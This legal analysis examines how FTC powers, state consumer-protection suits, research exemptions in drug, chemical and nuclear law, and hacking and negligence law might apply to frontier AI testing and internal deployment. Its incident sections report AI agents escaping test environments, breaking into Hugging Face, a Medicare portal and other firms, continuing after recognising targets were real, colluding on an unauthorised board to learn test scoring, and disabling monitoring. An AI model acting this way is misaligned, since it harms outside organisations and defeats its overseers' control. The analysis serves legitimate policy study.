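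### Demanding information

None of these problems prevents the FTC from investigating. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports and answer questions in writing, including about confidential business matters. The FTC uses this power to study an industry and doesn't have to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, mentions one such study from 2024, of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, OpenAI among them, to answer questions about companion chatbots, including how they tested for harm before deployment.

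The FTC could send a similar order to every frontier developer, asking which models its staff were using, what those models were allowed to do and what had gone wrong. Section 6(b) allows "annual or special" reports, so the FTC could repeat these questions each year, as it has long asked cigarette companies about their sales and marketing. Federal paperwork rules make it harder to ask the same questions of ten or more companies, but few companies build frontier models. Section 6(b) may be the best way under existing consumer law for regulators to learn which internal systems exist. An annual report would still miss a model that staff began using in February and the company released in April, unless the FTC asked at the right time.

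Before bringing any case, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that might apply. The FTC needs only reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant evidence. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand, but courts give the agency wide latitude at this stage. In a 1950 case about special reports from salt producers, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency may investigate even out of "official curiosity". Unless the agency plainly has no jurisdiction, judges usually wait until it brings a case to decide whether the statute covers the conduct.

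A developer could therefore lose a dispute over documents about an unreleased model and still win a later case about the model itself. The FTC might also learn a great deal that the public does not, because it normally keeps these investigations and the documents confidential.

### The investigation of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered the non-profit evaluation group METR. Section 5 generally doesn't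 apply to genuine non-profits, but the FTC can still demand evidence from them.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported the next day, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that each was more than 50 pages long. Her source said the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and would later send demands to other organisations. The request for both kinds of material suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, since the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what happened in their tests. Documents about safeguards would also be useful for an unfairness case.

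On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reported in early November that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the demand and said that people at other AI companies had received similar ones. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in the design of its models. Companies routinely list possible risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that the FTC could order those changes. By early November the FTC had announced no case against Anthropic.

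The investigation shows that the FTC is willing to use its consumer protection powers to ask about testing, including tests of models that no customer had used. It doesn't establish that Section 5 prohibits anything the companies did in those tests. Even full compliance with the demands wouldn't establish that, because companies often hand over documents without conceding that the law covers them.

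OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI models, so the FTC could bring a case only about how they advertised those models, without settling what it may do about an internal one. A case against a developer with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would be a much clearer test. The investigation also does not show that the FTC can find problems by itself, since the companies had already disclosed many of the incidents.

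A settlement would bind the company that signed it, and other developers would probably treat its terms as a guide, but it might leave the law unclear because no judge would have had to decide whether an unreleased model was likely to injure consumers. A judge would decide that question only if a developer contested a complaint and the FTC was willing to risk losing.

### Lawsuits by the states

State officials have gone further than the FTC. In a letter of 4 August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) complained to OpenAI about its testing of an experimental model. They demanded that the company stop all tests of the kind that had led to hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter was only a demand, but Alabama followed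 it with a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices act.

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They coordinated, but each filed in its own courts. Most of their allegations concern a released product. They accuse OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to dangerous advice.

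The suits involve unreleased models in two ways. Iowa and Nebraska cite the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, as evidence that the company misled customers about safety, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas wants a court to halt the testing of advanced models, and the development of self-improving ones, until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. It also seeks $10,000 per violation, according to Stan (2026) in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. If the violation is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT, a judge may question why the remedy should be to stop testing other models.

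California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its case is much more directly about work before release. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the central allegation is that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint also covers internal deployment, citing OpenAI's own finding that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found, and that it had since strengthened its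 safeguards.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the kind of evidence an argument about likely injury would need. Not all of these incidents were attacks, and many may have harmed nobody, but they would make it difficult to call the next escape unforeseeable.

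The nuisance claim avoids the main difficulty in the federal test, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, whether or not they are consumers. If California wins on that claim, the FTC will gain little, because it can't sue for nuisance. A ruling that the testing was an unfair business practice would be more useful to the FTC, since some California courts have borrowed the federal unfairness test for consumer cases.

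Florida might get a decision sooner because it has asked for a temporary injunction, which a judge can rule on before trial. It sued OpenAI on 1 June and filed the motion on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes the motion as a request to halt the development of OpenAI's models. Florida's statute requires its courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of Section 5, so the judge may have to consider, before the FTC has put the question to any court, whether developing a model can be unfair or deceptive.

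## Research exemptions, and laws that apply before anything is sold

Congress has several times required companies to deal with a regulator before they have anything to sell. A drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new compound to its first volunteer, and a laboratory must have a certificate before it keeps Ebola virus. None of these laws covers the training of an AI model as such, and no agency could plausibly stretch one that far. But they show that Congress can make a law apply before any sale, advertisement or injury to consumers.

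Many statutes include a research exemption, a clause that frees development, testing or scientific research from duties that would otherwise apply. A developer could describe almost everything it does with a model before release as research, so a law whose duties begin before release may achieve very little if its exemption is loose.

### Drugs, pathogens, nuclear material and prototypes

The FDA supervises drug research closely once it involves human subjects. Federal law bans the interstate shipment of unapproved drugs, but a company can get an exception for a trial by filing an investigational new drug application. The application includes the trial protocol, animal test results and a description of how the company makes the drug. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can stop it later with a "clinical hold". If the drug may have caused an unexpected death,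 the company must report it within seven days. Work in test tubes and animals needs no such application, so the FDA sees much less of it.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, applies to mere possession. Stix and colleagues explain that nobody may possess or use a listed pathogen, for any purpose, without a certificate of registration. An applicant must submit security, biosafety and incident response plans, and the Attorney General conducts a security risk assessment. Research has no general exemption, which makes sense because research laboratories are the obvious holders of these pathogens. A hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample can avoid registering if it promptly destroys the pathogen or hands it over. Congress first addressed transfers between laboratories, in a 1996 law, and extended registration to possession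 in 2002, after somebody had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators.

Nuclear law regulates both the possession of material and the facilities that use it. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, and further permission to build or run a reactor. It must tell the NRC how much material it wants, what it will do with it and how it will protect it, and NRC inspectors can check. Security requirements increase with the quantity, and the strictest begin at about 2 kilograms of plutonium. A university with a small research reactor needs a licence too, but the Atomic Energy Act limits the NRC to the minimum regulation of such reactors needed for safety and security.

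A manufacturer can design a prototype aircraft, build it and run its engines on the ground without an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it needs one to fly the aircraft. For test flights, the FAA issues experimental certificates for listed purposes, including research and development. The applicant tells the FAA what the experiment is for, roughly how long it will take and where the aircraft will fly. To protect people on the ground, test flights have to stay over open water or thinly populated areas. The aircraft also can't carry passengers or cargo for pay.

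### The exemption for small research quantities of chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical, meaning one that isn't on an official inventory. The notice describes the chemical, its uses and the amounts the company expects to make, and includes any health data the company has. The EPA must then decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is unlikely to. The company can't start until the EPA has decided. Before Congress amended the Act in 2016, a company could start if the EPA hadn't acted by the deadline.

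The EPA must also restrict a new chemical if it has too little information to judge the risk. It can prohibit manufacture, or allow it within limits while the company gathers data. The Federal Trade Commission is in almost the opposite position under the unfairness test. The power to act when information is missing may be the most useful part of the Act for a technology whose dangers are unknown until somebody tests it.

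The EPA's review of new chemicals causes delay. *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the agency was still exceeding its 90-day review period this year and had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June. Even a 90-day review would have lasted more than twice as long as Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use. In February, a Senate committee released a draft bill that would substantially change how the EPA reviews new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

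Chemists make many new molecules that never reach the market, and notifying the EPA about each one would be impractical. Congress therefore exempted chemicals that a company makes "only in small quantities" and solely for research. Industrial laboratories can use the exemption too, because the statute expressly includes research "for the development of a product". Stix and colleagues summarise it too narrowly, as an exemption for non-commercial research.

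A company doesn't have to apply for the exemption. According to the EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, whoever claims it bears the entire burden of proof, though in practice a company has to prove its case only if the EPA asks. To qualify under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), the company must make only a small quantity of the chemical, warn the people who work with it about health risks, and have a "technically qualified individual" use it or directly supervise its use.

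The word "small" is misleading, because a large batch can qualify if an experiment needs one. eCFR's *Definitions* (2026), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, defines a small quantity as no more than the research reasonably needs. The EPA explained in the Federal Register (1986) that no single limit would suit the variety of research in the chemical industry, and that everyone who commented on the point agreed. Under an equivalent rule for AI, even the largest training run in the world might qualify if the research needed it.

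The duty to warn is modest too. The company has to review what it already knows, such as a supplier's warning or a worker's bad reaction, but it need not run new tests. It can skip this review if all the work takes place in laboratories that handle unknown substances prudently. The supervision requirement is more demanding. The supervisor must understand the risks, enforce safe methods and take responsibility for safety assessments, so at least one person in the company is answerable for the experiment.

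A company loses the exemption if it uses any amount of the chemical for a commercial purpose other than research, with narrow exceptions for impurities and for finished articles, such as a car painted with an experimental pigment. It may supply the chemical to other researchers and charge for it, provided it tells them in writing that the chemical is for research only, but it may not supply consumers. Once the research is over, the company can throw away what is left, burn it as fuel or turn it into other chemicals, but it can't simply sell the surplus.

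If the company wants to try the chemical on a limited number of customers, it needs a separate exemption for test marketing. It must apply to the EPA, state the maximum quantity and number of recipients, and persuade the agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. The EPA has 45 days to answer. A rule like this would suit a limited release, such as that of Mythos Preview, better than internal use.

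The research exemption also leaves the EPA poorly informed. Companies have to keep records that the EPA can inspect, but they don't have to notify the agency that they are doing exempt research. This is probably tolerable for chemicals, because an ordinary laboratory accident mostly endangers the people in the laboratory. It would be much less tolerable for a model that can attack computers elsewhere.

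### Research on something that can copy itself

The EPA also regulates new microorganisms under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Act's research exemption is limited to "small quantities", which did not suit microorganisms because a small quantity of bacteria can multiply into a large one. More than 12 years after first raising this problem, EPA (1997) redefined the term for microorganisms, so research now qualifies if it is adequately contained, whatever the amount.

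Containment here means a physical structure, which eCFR's *Reporting Requirements and Review Processes for Microorganisms* (2026) describes as a "building or vessel which effectively surrounds and encloses the microorganism" and has features designed to stop it from leaving. The company still has to warn its researchers about health risks, according to FindLaw's *Activities conducted inside a structure* (2025). A researcher who wants to test a new microbe in a field generally has to file with the EPA first, and can use a special application for that one experiment.

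This is the closest parallel to software in any of the five regimes. A developer can easily copy a model's weights, so limiting the number of copies would do little. It matters a lot, however, whether a copy can get out or act on outside systems. An exemption for contained research would not have covered the test in which an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from its secured computer.

The parallel weakens when a regulator has to measure containment. The EPA's exemption for commercial production with low-risk microbes requires a process that kills at least 99.9999 percent of the organisms in liquid and solid waste, which the agency found manufacturers could readily do. It dropped a numerical standard for exhaust gases after companies complained that they would have to modify their equipment to measure the result. An AI regulator would have no comparable figure for how well a test environment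 contains a capable agent. Small failures are also more serious for AI, because one stolen copy of the weights gives the thief the whole model, while a few escaped low-risk bacteria will probably die.

The rules for microorganisms also come closer than the other regimes to explicitly treating internal deployment as a trigger. Manufacture for commercial purposes includes making a microorganism "for use by the manufacturer", so a company that engineers a bacterium to produce industrial enzymes in its own factory may have to notify the EPA even if it sells only the enzymes and the bacterium never leaves the building.

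### Which trigger would fit a model

The table matches each regime with the nearest event in the life of a frontier model.

| Regime | Trigger | Treatment of research | Nearest event for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigational drugs | Giving the drug to a person | FDA supervision from the first human trial | People start relying on the model |
| New chemicals | Manufacture | Exempt in small quantities, on conditions | The training run starts |
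| Listed pathogens | Possession | No general exemption | The developer holds the weights |
| Nuclear material and reactors | Possession, or building and running a facility | Licence required, with lighter rules for research reactors | The developer holds the weights, or runs a large data centre |
| Prototype aircraft | Flight | Allowed for a stated purpose, within limits | The developer connects the model to outside systems |

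Manufacture is the natural trigger for a training run, because a company must give notice before a chemical exists in commercial quantities, and nobody has to show that the chemical is dangerous. But a chemist can make and test a gram before deciding whether to make a tonne, whereas a developer can't make a small sample of a frontier model. The developer can train smaller models and extrapolate, but some abilities may become clear only at full size, so it has to train the full model to find out. In a notice filed before training, the developer could describe the computation, the data and the security arrangements, but could only guess at the model's abilities. An agency would therefore need to look again after training.

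A possession rule would cover more of the period before release, because a developer holds weights from early in pretraining until it deletes them. The rule would apply whether the developer was testing the model or using it for work. Deciding which models to cover would be difficult. The government can list anthrax because scientists know what it does, but a half-trained model has no record of causing harm. Congress would instead need a criterion that a developer can measure in advance, such as the amount of computation.

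Regulators already use rough measures to decide which tests need a permit. Stix and colleagues describe the permits that manufacturers need to test unregistered pesticides, and EPA rules presume that a company needs no permit for laboratory tests or for field trials on up to 10 acres of land. Acreage is a rough guide to danger, but anyone can measure it before the test begins. A threshold based on training computation would work in much the same way, though it would miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

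A possession rule could achieve less for model weights than for listed pathogens, because weights are easy to copy. Growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, which keeps the number of holders manageable. If a model's weights leaked onto the internet, regulators would have no realistic way to register every holder. The rule would be most useful before a leak, by giving the developer a reason to secure the weights and report any theft.

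A trigger based on facilities would help a regulator find training runs, since the data centres that can train a frontier model are large and hard to hide. It would work less well for internal deployment, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, and the developer can move the model to another site. Many data centres also run work for customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

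The drug rules fit neither stage well because they protect volunteers, who know that they are taking part and can refuse. The employees who use an internal model are not necessarily the people most at risk from it, and a developer can't get consent from everyone whose computer the model might attack. The aircraft rules come closer because they protect strangers. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer train and test a model in isolation but require permission before giving it internet access or control of outside systems. However, models have escaped from environments that developers thought were isolated, so a model could gain that access or control before anyone had asked for permission.

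### Telling research from operational use

A law that treats research more leniently needs a way to identify it. The EPA's guidance on chemicals says legitimate research generally includes "specific monitored tests undertaken as part of a planned program". This criterion is usable for most work, and it separates research from other activity in much the same way that Kwon and Casper distinguish development from internal deployment.

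The line fails when the model's everyday work is AI research. The chemicals exemption covers research on "such substance or another substance", so a chemist may make a new catalyst and use it to study a different chemical without giving notice of either. If the same words applied to AI, a model that wrote training code for its successor would be doing exempt research, even though that is the work the company most wanted from it. The developer could keep the exemption while the model helped build a more capable model, but would lose it if the model drafted an invoice.

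Chemical law can reasonably exempt research this broadly because an experimental catalyst has limited influence on the product made with it. Traces of the catalyst may remain in that product, and if the product is already on the inventory, the company can sell it without filing a notice for the catalyst. A model that generates training data could leave something much harder to detect in its successor, such as the corrupted behaviour that Delaney and colleagues worry about, and the company may then release that successor.

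Nuclear law has a clearer test, based on sales, that an accountant can check. Since 2019, the owner of a research reactor has been able to sell energy and other services and keep its research licence, as long as those sales recover no more than 75 percent of the reactor's annual costs. But this test would classify almost any internal model as research, because a model that only its maker uses has no sales, however valuable its work.

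A law could also require the company to prove that it is doing research. When the EPA was writing its rules for microorganisms, it considered presuming that all research in the open environment was commercial unless researchers showed otherwise. A similar rule for AI could presume that a model widely used by staff is operational unless the developer shows that the use is a planned test with an end date. This would discourage vague claims of research, but a developer could still write a test plan for work it wanted to do anyway.

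Some commenters on the EPA's proposals thought oversight should depend on risk rather than on whether research was commercial. The containment condition partly meets their objection, because the chance that a microbe will escape matters more to the neighbours than why it was made. For a model, the equivalent facts would include which systems it can reach and whether a person has to approve its actions. An inspector could also check these more easily than a developer's purpose, since a company's computers usually record the permissions it has given a model.

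## Tests and training runs that affect outsiders

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the work. No employee is known to have chosen the targets. The incidents therefore raise the question of how existing law treats an injury that a developer unintentionally causes during internal work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

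Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (models that pursue a task by taking many actions on a computer) broke into the systems that run it. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's data-processing workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

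OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and believed it had cut the models off from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which also had reduced safeguards in the test. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a law requiring approval before release would not have applied to it.

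METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on a board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. This fits poorly with the FTC chairman's view that the logs showed AI systems following their instructions.

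METR took no payment for the review, but OpenAI set the dates it could examine and could redact its findings. For the weeks before that period, the main source is OpenAI's account, which is fairly credible because it is unflattering. By 26 May, agents in training had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have, and an internal team noticed some of this access at about that time. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents under test that were probing the research network, and on-call staff decided the run could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

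### Three break-ins at Anthropic and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Each model had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

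Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after its reasoning identified the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to go further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. Only the research model was purely internal. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are commercial models, although Anthropic does not say whether each was already on sale at the time of its attack.

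Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. The distinction matters very little to the organisations affected. Anthropic's description is reasonable for the research model's run, but it is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that not everything was simulated.

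The Medicare incident began with a research task, not a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When it could not get the figures by ordinary means, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent saw no individual patient records. OpenAI also found that its models had entered or probed other Australian government services during training and evaluation. Rules that applied only to cybersecurity tests would not have covered the Medicare research task. The public accounts describe the agent as internal and without the usual safeguards, but they don't establish whether the same model was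 ever released to customers.

The evidence about US government sites is more limited. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* quotes Florida's September motion, which alleges that OpenAI agents tried to hack the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic models had tried to access government sites and that one had sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. Neither article makes clear which models were involved or whether outsiders could already use them.

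### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | Who discovered it | When the victim learned who was responsible | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
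| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, by email | About 24 September |

Hugging Face was the only victim in the table known to have detected its attacker unaided. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI writes that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which led it to discover its connection to the intrusion a day later. In its lawsuit, California presents OpenAI as having learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's account is more detailed, but on either account OpenAI took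 about a week to find out.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest were about three months old. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, waited even longer to be told after the developer knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) then reported the prime minister's announcement. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

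Journalists forced at least one disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in early September that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported the incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

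OpenAI has disclosed much more since then. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old records and had notified over 100 organisations. Outsiders still cannot tell how complete the disclosures are. OpenAI gave California's attorney general a figure of more than 80 losses of control, higher than any it had given the public, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas largely with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

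### Who had a duty to notify anyone

For the most part, the developers appear to have had no legal duty to tell their victims. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain thefts of personal data, but the duty falls on the company that held the data. If OpenAI's agents had taken identity numbers from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify its users, but OpenAI would not. Similarly, a 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks on their own systems to the government once its rules take effect. Lawmakers assumed that intruders would be criminals, who were unlikely to report their own attacks.

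These laws can apply to a developer if its agents expose data it holds about its customers. Florida's filing alleges that OpenAI agents posted images from ChatGPT users online, which some states' laws might cover, depending on what the images contained. Some newer state laws also require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to officials.

Federal policy on AI added no general duty to notify. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models, does not require developers to notify customers. The firm advises companies to demand contract terms that require notice of escapes and autonomous behaviour. Such terms would help a developer's customers, but a victim like Services Australia may have no contract with the developer.

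### The intent requirement in federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal statute against hacking. Its central offence is "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. It has no exception for research or testing and applies whether or not a model has been released, so it can apply to tests and training runs.

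The difficulty is proving that the engineer accessed the computer "intentionally". The 1986 Act replaced a requirement that the access be "knowing", and the Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude people who enter a computer by mistake or through carelessness. An engineer who starts a test intends the model to attack the machines in the test. If the model attacks a stranger's machine instead, the engineer has made the kind of mistake that Congress meant to exclude.

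In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not picked the individual machines or meant to harm them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. A developer therefore can't escape liability simply because software chose the target or nobody meant any harm. But Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic say they believed their models could not reach any.

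A prosecutor might argue that the agent itself had the intent, since the records show agents planning the intrusion in detail. A company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But those rules concern human beings, and a court would have to extend them to software, since describing a product as an "agent" does not make it a legal agent.

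Another argument is that managers knew what would happen, since courts often treat people as intending a result they know is practically certain. But only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500, so nobody starting a single run could have been certain that it would lead to a break-in. A break-in becomes likely over enough runs, which would help the FTC prove an unfair practice, but starting many risky runs normally counts as recklessness. The Act punishes reckless damage only when it follows an intentional intrusion.

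Prosecutors can sometimes prove deliberate ignorance instead of knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks careless in hindsight, but staff had investigated the alert and found activity on the company's own network. Prosecutors would have a far stronger case against a manager who learned that agents were inside another company's computers and left them running.

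For the US government sites, prosecutors would also have to show that the access was unauthorised or that somebody intended it to be. Requesting a page that anyone may read is generally not hacking, even if an agent requests it thousands of times. The Act specifically protects the government's non-public computers and covers failed attempts, but an attempt also requires intent.

Victims can sue under the same Act for compensation and an injunction, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably count the cost of investigating and repairing the damage toward that amount. It would still have to prove the intentional violation, though by the lower standard of proof in civil cases. Congress also barred suits under the Act for negligent software design, and a developer would probably argue that this covers any complaint about a badly trained model.

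No federal charges over any of these incidents appear to have become public by the end of November. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malice does not rule out a conviction, since Morris was convicted without it, but a victim who says this would be a weak witness for the prosecution.

### A lawsuit under California's hacking law

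A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. The suit relies on California's hacking statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The part about causing access fits a developer better than the federal wording does, because OpenAI certainly caused the access by running the test. LASST still has to show that OpenAI did so knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI already knew that hundreds of agents were out of control.

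The suit also uses a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a company that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The suit still lacks proof of knowledge, however. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its agents and still deny that it knew they would leave the test environment. It has called the suit completely without merit.

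The agents entered Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* explains that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The unfair competition law LASST is using does not provide for damages, so if it wins, the likely result would be an injunction. The states' suits would not directly compensate the organisations the agents broke into either.

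### Negligence claims by the victims

Negligence is a matter of state law and does not require proof of intent. A victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. The same rules apply to released and internal models. The internal case is simpler in one respect, because there is no customer who might have chosen the target and share the blame.

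Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had removed its safeguards for the test, knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and resumed testing within two days. It concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI could answer that it patched the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had discovered. It could also point to the value of measuring dangerous capabilities before release. Even if a court accepted these arguments, it might still question OpenAI's failure to monitor agents that had already escaped once.

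OpenAI publicly replied to California that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That would be a weak defence, because American courts have held since the 1930s that an entire industry can be careless. The reply also makes the harm look more foreseeable. By May 2026 a developer could have read about Mythos Preview's escape in Anthropic's April report.

Anthropic's victims could instead point to the measures that the company itself lists as ones that could have prevented the break-ins, such as checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic and Irregular might each blame the other for the misunderstanding. Both could also argue that a victim with weak passwords was partly at fault, which would reduce the damages in most states.

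The most serious obstacle for outsiders suing for negligence is that courts in many states do not let them recover purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a nearby gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. A company that pays engineers to investigate a break-in has suffered a financial loss, and courts disagree about whether copied or corrupted data counts as damaged property. The rule would matter much less if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died.

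Hugging Face may instead be able to sue for breach of contract, because OpenAI was its customer and presumably accepted its terms of service. A breach claim generally doesn't require proof of intent or carelessness, but terms of service often limit what either side can recover. Services Australia would have trouble with any of these claims because it would need to prove that the intrusion caused it a loss, and as far as anyone knows, no patient's records were exposed.

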